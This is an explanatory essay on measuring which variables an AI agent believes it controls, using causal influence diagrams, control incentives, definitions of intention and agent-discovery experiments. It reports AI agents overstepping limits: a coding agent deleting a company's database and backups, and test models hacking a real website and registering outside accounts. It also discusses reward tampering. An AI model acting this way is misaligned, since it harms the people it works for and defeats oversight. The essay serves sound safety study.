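# Measuring which variables an AI agent treats as within its own control

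## Actual influence and believed influence

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as which post to show, which command to run or which way to steer. To choose well, it needs some picture, explicit or not, of what its actions change. This picture can be wrong. The agent may ignore something it could easily change because its picture doesn't connect its actions to that thing, or it may try to change something it can't. The picture also determines which parts of the world the agent has a motive to influence, so the people who build and oversee agents would like to be able to read it.

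Both kinds of error have occurred in practice. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the nickname Claudius. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius announced on the morning of 1 April that it would deliver products to customers "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It could set prices and send messages, but it had no body and so could not deliver anything. Taken at face value, the announcement shows that Claudius overestimated what it could do.

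OpenAI (2026) described the opposite error in a security test, where a model underestimated how far its actions reached. The testing firm Irregular told the model that it had no internet access and instructed it to attack a fictional target. However, a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, and the target happened to share its name with a real domain. The model broke into the real website, mistaking it for part of the simulation.

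### A recommender, its posts and its users

A variable is anything that can take more than one value, such as the weather or a user's mood. A causal graph shows variables as points, with an arrow from one to another wherever the first directly affects the second. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a recommender chooses a post, the post can shift the user's opinion, and both affect whether the user clicks. The graph has arrows from post to opinion, from opinion to click, and from post to click.

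Suppose the recommender has only two posts, one polarising and one neutral, and a user ends up either roused or calm. The probabilities below are invented.

| Post shown | User becomes roused | Roused user clicks | Calm user clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The recommender wants clicks and nothing else.

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) defines one event as a cause of another if an outside intervention that changed the first would also change the second. The cause is direct if this holds even with every other variable fixed. The arrow from post to click represents a direct cause because, for a user who is roused either way, swapping the neutral post for the polarising one raises the chance of a click from 0.4 to 0.8.

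Setting a variable from outside (intervening) can give different numbers from seeing what value it has (observing). Suppose the recommender shows each post to half its users. Out of every 100 users, 30 become roused after the polarising post and 5 after the neutral one, so most of the roused users in the logs saw the polarising post. From the table, the click rate in the logs is 0.74 for roused users and 0.37 for calm users. If something outside the system, such as an ugly debate on television, roused every user regardless of the post, half would still see each post, and the overall click rate would be 0.6. If an outside force calmed everyone instead, the rate would be 0.35. Rousing users therefore raises the click rate by 25 percentage points, but the difference in the logs is 37 points because it also includes the effect of the post they saw.

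In standard notation, P(click | roused) is 0.74 and P(click | do(roused)) is 0.6, where "do" marks an intervention. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman, 2013) explains that a decision maker needs the second kind of probability because associations among variables are not enough to predict the effects of actions.

Everitt and colleagues define the "do" precisely using Judea Pearl's structural causal models. Each variable gets a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a random term of its own. For the opinion, the random term could be a number between 0 and 1 drawn for each user. The user becomes roused after the polarising post if the number is below 0.6, and after the neutral post only if it is below 0.1. An intervention on the opinion replaces this function with a constant, which removes the arrow from post to opinion and leaves all the other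 functions unchanged.

An intervention on the post works the same way, and it gives a measure of **actual influence**, the difference an agent's action really makes to a variable. For the opinion this is

P(roused | do(polarising)) − P(roused | do(neutral)) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

This figure is the share of users whose reaction depends on which post they see. Half of all users draw a random number between 0.1 and 0.6, and they would be roused by one post and calm after the other. The rest would end up the same whichever post they saw.

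### Two recommenders with different pictures

Unlike the other variables, the post gets its function from the agent rather than from the world. That function is the agent's policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions, possibly with some randomness. In an example from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones's watering policy determines when he turns on his lawn sprinkler. The recommender here observes nothing about a user in advance, so its policy is simply a choice of post, or a probability for each post.

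An agent that chooses a policy for its consequences relies on a subjective model, which is the causal picture, including its own actions, on which it acts or appears to act. The same kind of graph can represent this model or the world itself, and the two can differ. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *The Reasons that Agents Act* with an old philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's driving determined whether his uncle lived, but in his subjective model the pedestrian was someone else, and his driving at that moment had no effect on his uncle. Ward and colleagues conclude that Louis did not intentionally kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, even though he wanted him dead.

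**Believed influence** is the same subtraction as before, carried out in the agent's subjective model. Two versions of the recommender show how far it can vary while the world stays the same:

- The informed recommender has the whole table right. Its believed influence on opinion is 0.5, which matches the actual influence.
- The mistaken recommender believes that a user is roused with probability 0.1 whatever it shows. Its graph lacks the arrow from post to opinion, and its believed influence on opinion is 0.

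They agree on everything else. Both have the right click probabilities for roused and calm users, and both want clicks. If they show different posts to get clicks, only the difference in believed influence can explain it.

An agent can misjudge its influence without malfunctioning. If all the recommender's data came from a period when it showed only neutral posts, one user in ten would be roused throughout, and the data would contain no evidence that this share could change. More data won't necessarily fix the problem, because an agent interprets data using the causal links it already assumes. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) models a decision maker who uses a fixed causal graph to interpret a record of past actions and outcomes.

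### Five questions that are easy to confuse

An agent's actual influence is a fact about the world, so anyone who can randomise the posts and survey the users can measure it without knowing anything about the agent. Believed influence is harder to measure because no one observes it directly. The two obvious methods are asking the agent and watching what it does, and they don't always give the same result.

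Asking an agent what it can influence measures only the influence it reports. Claudius's promise to deliver in person was such a report, and it's unclear whether anything in the model's decision-making corresponded to it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid drawn in text, where an agent that moves into a wall stays in place. In three of the collisions they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it chose, and it chose that direction anyway. Its report suggests it knew the move would change nothing, but its choice alone would suggest it expected the move to work. These three hand-picked failures show that this can happen, but not how often. The researchers also questioned the model in separate runs, so the answer and the move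 didn't come from a single pass of computation.

**Implied influence** is the believed influence an observer must attribute to an agent to explain its choices. If Mr Jones waters his lawn through every dry week, a neighbour could fairly conclude that he thinks water makes the grass green. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a prediction test to address doubts about whether "belief" is the right word for anything inside a language model. They gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. From some of the responses they inferred a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with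 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

That is decent evidence that it is useful to describe strong models as having beliefs. However, it concerns beliefs about facts, such as whether a patient is ill, and a model could be coherent about those but incoherent about what its own actions will change. In the same study, the probabilities that models stated were fairly good measures of the hidden number. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), however, reports that in medical diagnosis tasks, stated probabilities often failed to capture all the information behind models' choices, although the shortfall was small for the strongest models.

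Choices are imperfect evidence of an agent's beliefs because they also depend on its goals. A recommender that keeps showing the neutral post may believe that posts don't affect opinions, or it may believe that posts rouse people and prefer them calm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad and points out that observers are often unsure of both an AI system's beliefs and its desires, so they have to infer both from its actions. Still, *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) proves that, under suitable assumptions, a person's preferences over interventions can reveal their causal judgements.

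An agent can believe that it influences something without wanting to. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but he wouldn't bother if the insurance money were guaranteed. An agent can also benefit from an outcome that it can't cause. In their recommender example, the best outcome for the algorithm is a user who falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching, but the algorithm can't make this happen. Under their definition, an agent can only intend effects that it believes it can have, so the algorithm doesn't intend this one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes a similar approach to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. An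 agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event only if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward.

The fifth question is what the agent is permitted to affect, which can easily differ from what it is able to affect. In April 2026 an AI coding agent at the company PocketOS ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted the company's database along with the backups. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the founder as saying it did so "entirely on its own initiative". Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* adds that the agent had found an access token with far wider powers than anyone at the company knew about. The agent was therefore able to delete the database, but nobody had given it permission. When asked to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only "staging", the company's test environment.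 If so, it both underestimated its influence and overstepped its permission. But it wrote that explanation after the deletion, so the explanation may not match what the agent believed when it acted.

An agent also needs some way to learn what it's allowed to do. In another of the security tests that OpenAI described, the testers meant their agents to attack only a simulated network but never specified what the agents were allowed to do with the open internet connection. One model used it to sign up for accounts with outside services. Even if the model had known exactly what it could influence, it couldn't have worked out from that alone what it was allowed to do.

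Suppose an outsider has to find out which of the two recommenders a website is running. A theorist can derive which post each one would show and whether it has an incentive to rouse people, and can quantify how much an agent can change through its actions. An experimenter can change the posts' effects and observe whether the recommender's choices, or the behaviour a learning algorithm learns, change in response. If the recommender is a language model, the outsider can also ask it what its posts do, or look for the answer in the network's internal activity, and check either answer against its behaviour.

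## What causal influence diagrams say about the motive to control a variable

Of the two recommenders, only the informed one, whose causal model includes the arrow from post to opinion, can have a reason to rouse its users. Researchers can work this out with a **causal influence diagram**, a causal graph with separate types of node for the agent's decisions, its objectives and all other variables. Decision analysts used influence diagrams to help people choose well, while Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do once someone trains it to pursue an objective. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to state the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

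### Adding a decision and a goal to the graph

In the recommender's diagram, the post is a decision node and the opinion is an ordinary node. The click is a utility node, whose value (1 for a click, 0 for none) the agent tries to maximise. Arrows can't form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes the variable before choosing. No arrows lead to the recommender's post, but if the recommender first read the user's old comments, there would be an arrow from comments to post.

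The diagram contains only the arrows, so any calculation also requires the functions behind them. A **structural causal influence model** consists of the diagram, a function for every node except the decision, and probabilities for the mutually independent random terms. When the agent selects a policy, the policy supplies the missing function, and the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model in which interventions work as before. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

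The modeller has to choose which variables to include as nodes. A modeller who leaves out opinion and draws a single arrow from post to click can still get the right click rates and predict which post the informed recommender will show, but nobody could use that diagram to ask whether the recommender has a reason to change opinions. Everitt and colleagues reply that the causal structure often follows from how the designers built the agent and its objective. That is fair for what a system observes and what it gets rewarded for, but it helps much less with how people form opinions. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a mechanical rule for adding value nodes. Given a causal graph and the value that each variable contributes locally, the modeller adds one value node for each variable that contributes something, with arrows from that variable and from its direct effects. The rule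 leaves less to the modeller's judgment, but someone still has to supply the list of variables.

Two diagrams can also give the same predictions but show different incentives. Suppose the polarising post roused every user and the neutral post roused none. A modeller could then delete the arrow from opinion to click, attribute the whole effect to the arrow from post to click, and still predict the same posts, opinions and clicks under every policy. Everitt and colleagues give an abstract example in which only the diagram with the extra arrow correctly shows an incentive. Nobody could tell from logs of the recommender's behaviour which diagram was correct. Someone would have to rouse or calm users by other means and see whether their clicking changed.

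### Wanting control and having it

A variable has positive **value of control** if the agent could gain utility by being allowed to set it. Decision theorists picture a "hypothetical wizard" who offers to control the variable for a fee, and the value of control is the most the agent should pay. Everitt and colleagues let the agent replace the variable's function with a new function g that has the same inputs. The value of control is positive if

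max over policies of E[U] < max over policies and g of E[U with g in place],

where U is the agent's utility and E is the expected value. Without the wizard, the informed recommender can get 0.60 clicks per user at best. With the wizard's help it would rouse everyone, show the polarising post and get 0.80. Its value of control over opinion is therefore 0.20.

This measure covers variables that the agent cannot influence. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. A fuller version of the recommender diagram has a node for users' opinions before they saw any posts. The system would gain from controlling those opinions too, although no post can change them.

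Everitt and colleagues therefore define a narrower concept for predicting how an agent will use the powers it has. An agent has an **instrumental control incentive** on a variable X when its decision affects its utility through X. In an informal account of the theory, Everitt, Fox and colleagues imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if changing the first copy would change the expected utility.

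In symbols, let X(d) be the value that X would take if the decision were d. Let U(X(d)) be the utility if X took that value while the agent followed its actual policy in every other respect. This is a nested counterfactual, because the answer to one hypothetical question (what would X have been?) becomes the starting point of another (what would the utility then be?). There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, the agent could face some situation with some alternative decision d for which

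E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take into account what the agent observes in that situation. The recommender observes nothing, so it only ever faces one situation.

For the recommender, one copy of the decision is the post that shapes the user's opinion, and the other is the post that the user can click on. The earlier table of probabilities gives the expected clicks for each combination:

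| Post the user can click on | Post that shapes the opinion | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Polarising | Polarising | 0.60 |
| Polarising | Neutral | 0.35 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.40 |
| Neutral | Polarising | 0.40 |

The informed recommender expects 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 clicks from the polarising post and 0.40 from the neutral one, so it shows the polarising post. If it showed that post but users had the opinions they would have had after seeing the neutral one, it would expect 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35 clicks. Since 0.35 differs from 0.60, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

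The polarising post's advantage comes entirely from its effect on opinions. With opinions held at their neutral level, it gets 0.05 fewer clicks than the neutral post. Its effect on opinions adds 0.25, which leaves it 0.20 ahead.

The definition requires only that the two utilities differ, so to find which way an agent would push a variable, one must also check the sign of the difference. Suppose calm users clicked on the polarising post with probability 0.9 instead of 0.3. The recommender would still polarise, and would get a utility of 0.84, but it would get 0.89 if users kept the opinions left by the neutral post. The incentive would still be present, because the decision would still affect utility through opinion, but rousing users would now reduce clicks.

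Side effects don't create an instrumental control incentive either. If roused users also quarrelled with their families, and the quarrels had no effect on clicks, the recommender would have no such incentive on quarrels, however many it caused. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds a separate concept, the impact incentive, for an agent's tendency to influence a variable whether or not the influence serves its goal.

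### Reading incentives off the arrows

Both concepts have a test that needs only the diagram. An instrumental control incentive on X requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram, post → opinion → click is such a path.

The test for value of control is looser because it assumes the agent has the ability to control X. It requires only a directed path from X to the utility, after the analyst has deleted any arrows that bring the agent information it has no use for. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the deletion with a system that recommends how many calories to eat. The system sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance computed from that count alone. The estimate adds no information, so the analyst deletes its arrow to the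 recommendation, and the system would gain nothing by controlling it. The tracker's firmware has value of control because better firmware would make the step count more accurate and improve the recommendations.

An instrumental control incentive also requires a path from the decision to X, because an agent can't act through a variable that its decision doesn't affect. Mr Jones would like to control the weather to help his lawn, but the diagram has no arrow from his sprinkler to the weather.

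There can be no incentive without the full path, because if that path is missing, either no directed path leads from the decision to X or none leads from X to the utility.

- Suppose none leads from the decision to X. Then, for any values of the random terms, X comes out the same whatever the agent decides. X(d) equals X, so replacing X with X(d) changes nothing.
- Suppose none leads from X to the utility. Then X(d) may differ from X, but the utility is the same whatever value X takes.

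Either way, U(X(d)) equals U for every alternative decision, and so there is no incentive.

If a diagram has the full path, at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive, though others may not. Everitt and colleagues show this by building such a model. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value that a decision of 0 would have given it, the utility would be 0.

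A missing path therefore proves that there is no incentive, but a path shows only that some set of numbers would produce one. Suppose half of all users clicked on the polarising post, whether roused or calm, while 20 per cent of roused users and 40 per cent of calm ones clicked on the neutral post. Opinion would still affect clicks on the neutral post, so every arrow would stay in place. But the recommender would show the polarising post and get a click rate of 0.50 whatever users' opinions were, so it would have no incentive to change them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that graphs can overestimate incentives in this way. They expected such cases to be rare, because mathematicians had already shown that similar coincidences almost never occur for a closely related property of causal graphs.

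Weak incentives are a bigger problem than rare coincidences. If roused users clicked on the polarising post with probability 0.501 and calm users with probability 0.5, the incentive would be negligible, but the diagram would look the same as if it were very strong. Everitt and colleagues say their results don't help compare the strength of incentives. When the probabilities are known, the nested counterfactual gives the incentive's size, which was 0.25 clicks per user in the main example, but the graphical test is appealing because it works without them.

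Even so, the test can reveal motives that the designer didn't plan for. In a 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues consider a system that earns reward for answering questions correctly. People read its answers and act on them, so there is a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. If investors trust the system, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt could cause the bankruptcy.

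Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive to control one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a recommender with no incentive to control a user's opinion but a strong one to control how angry the user's comments are might well choose the same posts as one that did have an incentive to control opinion.

### When there is more than one decision

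These theorems apply to diagrams with a single decision, but real recommenders show one post after another, and Monday's post can change the opinion a user brings to Tuesday's. An analyst can treat the whole policy as one decision that the agent makes at the start. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that the analyst can then no longer tell which individual decision an incentive belongs to.

The alternative is to analyse one decision at a time and hold the rest fixed. *MONA* (2025) does this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards over many steps. It proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, when taking an action, has an instrumental control incentive on every state and reward from that step onwards. The paper also proposes a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate results and an overseer's approval. An agent trained this way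 has this incentive only on the current step's state and rewards.

Holding the other decisions fixed is risky if they would change. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses an older concept, strategic reliance, to identify which decisions depend on each other. For example, Tuesday's decision relies on Monday's if changing the policy for Monday alone can change which policy is best for Tuesday. A test on the graph can rule this out for some pairs of decisions, and analysts can then study the decisions in those pairs separately.

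Incentives are harder to analyze when the decisions belong to different agents. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) notes that ordinary influence diagrams represent only one agent's decisions, so strategic interaction needs diagrams with several agents. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a case in which the single-decision test misses something important. Many learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions to get a high score, and a critic, which scores those actions and whose goal is to predict the actual reward. The action affects the state of the world, and the state affects the reward, but no path leads from the action through the state to the actor's utility, which is just the critic's score. By this test, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. In practice it behaves as though it had one, because the critic learns to give high scores to actions that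 lead to reward. The researchers suggest using the test only where nothing else in the system would adapt to the hypothetical change.

### Whose diagram it has to be

An influence diagram, like any causal graph, can represent either the world or the agent's subjective model, as Ward and colleagues note. For the mistaken recommender, the two diagrams give different answers. A diagram of the world contains the path post → opinion → click, so an analyst using it would conclude that the recommender may have a motive to rouse people. The recommender's own model lacks the arrow from post to opinion. It expects 0.35 clicks from the polarising post and 0.40 from the neutral one, so it shows the neutral post. Substituting the opinions that the polarising post would have produced does not change its expectations, because it thinks those opinions would be the same. It therefore has no instrumental control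 incentive on opinion, and an analyst needs the diagram of its subjective model to predict this correctly.

A diagram of the world is still useful for predicting what training will encourage. If a training process tries both posts and reinforces whichever gets more clicks, it will favour the polarising post regardless of the causal model the recommender started with.

The mistaken recommender has positive value of control over opinion. If the wizard roused every user, the recommender would show the polarising post and get 0.80 clicks instead of 0.40. This gain of 0.40 is twice what the informed recommender would get from the same intervention. The mistaken recommender leaves users alone only because it doesn't know that its posts can rouse them. If it found out, it would expect 0.60 clicks from the polarising post and switch to it, with no change in its goals.

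Value of control is worth checking even for variables that an agent supposedly can't reach. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves can make the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code. An agent that found such a sequence could in principle use it to rewrite its own reward. A designer diagramming the game would probably not include an arrow from the buttons to the reward function, and the agent would have no motive to tamper until it discovered the connection.

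Even the agent's own diagram predicts its choices only if the agent chooses well by its own standards. Everitt and colleagues admitted in 2019 that their assumption of perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defended it as a description of what increasingly intelligent systems approach. The predictions also depend on the agent judging its options by what they would cause, which some possible agents don't do.

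### From incentives to intentions

An incentive is a property of a decision problem and its optimal policies, but Ward and colleagues wanted to know what a particular agent was trying to do when it chose its policy. Their definition generalises the reasoning about Bob, who wouldn't have burned down his garage if the insurance money had been guaranteed. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some alternative action would have made that alternative just as good for the agent.

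Formally, take the agent's policy π, an alternative policy π′ and a set of variables Y. Fix Y at the values it would have under π, then compare:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as under π].

If this holds, and no smaller set of variables would do, the agent intended those values of Y. The set can have several members because people often act for several reasons. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction. None of these alone would make her donate, and she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because guaranteeing it adds nothing. The full definition also allows the outcomes to be fixed in just the circumstances where the agent was aiming at them.

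The comparison uses the agent's subjective model, which is why an agent can intend only effects it believes it can have. If every available policy leads to the same outcome in that model, fixing the outcome changes nothing, so the outcome can never belong to the smallest set. The mistaken recommender therefore can't intend to rouse anyone, even if someone makes it show polarising posts that rouse people.

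Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive: a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. In a model with specific numbers, though, an agent can have the incentive without the intention, as the informed recommender does. If users' opinions were fixed as the polarising post would leave them, showing the neutral post instead would still be worse, with 0.40 clicks (last row of the table) rather than 0.60. By this definition, the informed recommender intends the clicks but doesn't intend to rouse anyone.

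This is because roused users are useful to the recommender only when it shows them the polarising post. If roused users clicked on every post with probability 0.8, the neutral post would get 0.64 with their opinions fixed in this way, and rousing them would count as intended. For someone overseeing the recommender, the original verdict that rousing users is not intended looks too lenient. If the recommender's posts stopped affecting opinions and only one user in ten was roused, it would drop the polarising post. Its influence on opinion is clearly part of why it polarises, and the instrumental control incentive captures that.

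Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version for observers who don't know the agent's beliefs and goals. The observer fixes the outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome, again provided that no smaller set would do.

They prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it maximises expected utility under every possible intervention on its environment. It must also stick with its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative, as Bob does when he doesn't start a fire that would gain him nothing. To see why optimality matters, suppose an agent switches policy once the outcome is fixed, but didn't subjectively intend that outcome. Fixing the outcome at the value the original policy would have produced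 leaves that policy as good as before. Because the agent didn't intend the outcome, the original policy is still better than the alternative, so an optimal agent wouldn't have switched.

The assumption of robust optimality rules out the agents whose beliefs an overseer would most like to check. The mistaken recommender shows the neutral post when the polarising one would get more clicks, so it isn't optimal in the real world and the theorem doesn't apply to it. An observer who relies on the equivalence has already assumed that the agent's beliefs are accurate enough for it to make the best choice every time.

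Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on two kinds of system. The first was a set of agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, where it normally sits. When the experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change its behaviour, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin. Checking every combination of outcomes would have been infeasible, so the test on the first agent shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason, on its own, for heading to the end of the level.

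Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that an outcome was guaranteed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

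In another test, the researchers instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. The researchers also told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It then tried to get the user to say "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it, as an agent with an instrumental goal should. These are single demonstrations with no success rates, so they show how to apply the definition but not how reliable it is.

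In a final example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied literally, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case the added sentence changed its beliefs about what its translation would do. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The researchers had meant to fix one outcome and leave everything else alone, but a sentence in a prompt can also change what a language model believes or is trying to do.

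## Changing what actions cause and watching whether the agent adapts

To draw an influence diagram, a modeller has to say in advance which node is the decision and which is the goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that could identify them instead. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would pick another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

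The same idea works for single variables. The informed recommender from the previous section would stop recommending the polarising post if posts no longer affected opinions. If it kept recommending the post anyway, the recommender's effect on opinions might be incidental.

### Mechanism variables

To change what an action causes, an experimenter has to change the rule that produces the outcome. Forcing every user to be roused only sets the value of their opinion, whereas lowering the chance that a polarising post rouses a user, say from 0.6 to 0.1, changes the rule that produces the opinion.

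Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a **mechanism variable**, a node that represents this rule. The opinion's mechanism contains the chances of being roused after each post, and the click's mechanism contains the click probabilities. The post's mechanism is the recommender's policy. A graph with both kinds of node is called a mechanised causal graph.

Arrows can also run from one mechanism to another. An arrow from the opinion's mechanism to the policy means that the recommender would follow a different policy if people reacted differently to posts. Researchers who study causality often assume that no such arrows exist. This is reasonable for physical processes. For example, air gets colder with altitude by the same law in flat and mountainous countries. The assumption fails for agents, and the experiments look for the arrows that violate it.

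### A mouse on ice

In the paper's introductory example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right.

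The first algorithm takes the variables two at a time, mechanisms included. The experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one of the pair, and draws an arrow if the other changes. For the ordinary variables this gives choice → position → cheese. For the mechanisms, the experiments go as follows:

- Put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9. Going right now succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so the mouse switches to going left. This gives an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy.
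- Put the cheese back and make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75. Going right again succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the mouse again switches. This gives an arrow from the position's mechanism to the policy.
- Impose a different policy on the mouse. Neither the ice nor the cheese responds, so no arrows run the other way.

At this point the position and the cheese look equally important to the mouse. To find out which it wants for its own sake, the experimenter repeats the tests with part of the graph disconnected. When getting cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only because of the cheese. Nothing comes after the cheese in the graph, so there is nothing to disconnect there, and the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is. It stops only if the experimenter disconnects its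 choice from its position, because its choice then has no effect.

Kenton and colleagues call a mechanism arrow from W to V terminal if V's mechanism still responds to W's when W no longer affects anything downstream, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything downstream. The second algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism and a utility if one leaves it. It assigns decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows to the same agent. The mouse's graph has a single terminal arrow, from the cheese to the choice, so the choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the position is neither.

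The informed recommender would give the same result. It adapts to how opinions form, but it would stop doing so if clicks no longer depended on posts or opinions, so opinion is a means to its goal of getting clicks.

### What the experimenter has to assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that the agent chooses the best policy after every combination of changes, which it can do only if it is aware of them. For the mouse, they imagine an experimenter who makes the same change to the ice in each of many rounds and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle before recording its policy. Changing the ice in only one round, without warning, would not show whether the mouse adapts. Experiments with people are easier because the experimenter can tell them about the change.

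A failure to adapt is therefore hard to interpret. The system may have no goal that depends on the variable, may not have detected the change, or may not be capable of finding the better policy. The mistaken recommender would not detect the change, and so would fail the test, if it received no information about how its posts affect people.

Three of the other assumptions are fairly mild: agents don't switch between equally good policies for no reason, only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences, and the experimenter can make any variable follow any rule. The third is mild only in a simulation, because an experimenter can't, for example, reset how easily real people get angry.

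The remaining assumption concerns how decisions connect to goals, and the paper shows two errors the procedure can make without it. The procedure counts a person and a robot as one agent if they have the same utility. It can also fail to recognise one of two agents as an agent when each affects only the other's payoff.

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller included. If the recommender's graph left out the click, opinion would be labelled a utility, and rousing people would appear to be the recommender's goal rather than a means of getting clicks.

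### When the experiment contradicts the diagram

Everitt and colleagues proposed a safer recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using predictions from a model of the user's original opinion. Their diagram has no path from the post through the user's later opinion to the reward, so they concluded that this recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the later opinion.

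Kenton, Everitt and colleagues point out that the conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. Engineers commonly get them from a model fitted to past clicks. If people began to react differently to posts, the click data would change, which would change the predictions and then the recommender's policy. The recommender would be adapting to how its posts change people, even though the diagram shows no such path. The original conclusion could still be right if the predictions were made in some other way, but the diagram would be the same in both cases.

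They conclude that an incentive analysis based on the diagram is trustworthy only if no mechanism except a decision's has incoming arrows. This seriously restricts its use in machine learning, where many components are fitted to data that other components helped produce.

The actor and critic from the previous section are another case, because the critic's scores adapt to what the actor's actions cause.

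### Adapting now or only after retraining

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room gets cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most reinforcement learning systems. The training process adapts to changes in what actions cause, while the finished policy, which no longer learns, generally doesn't.

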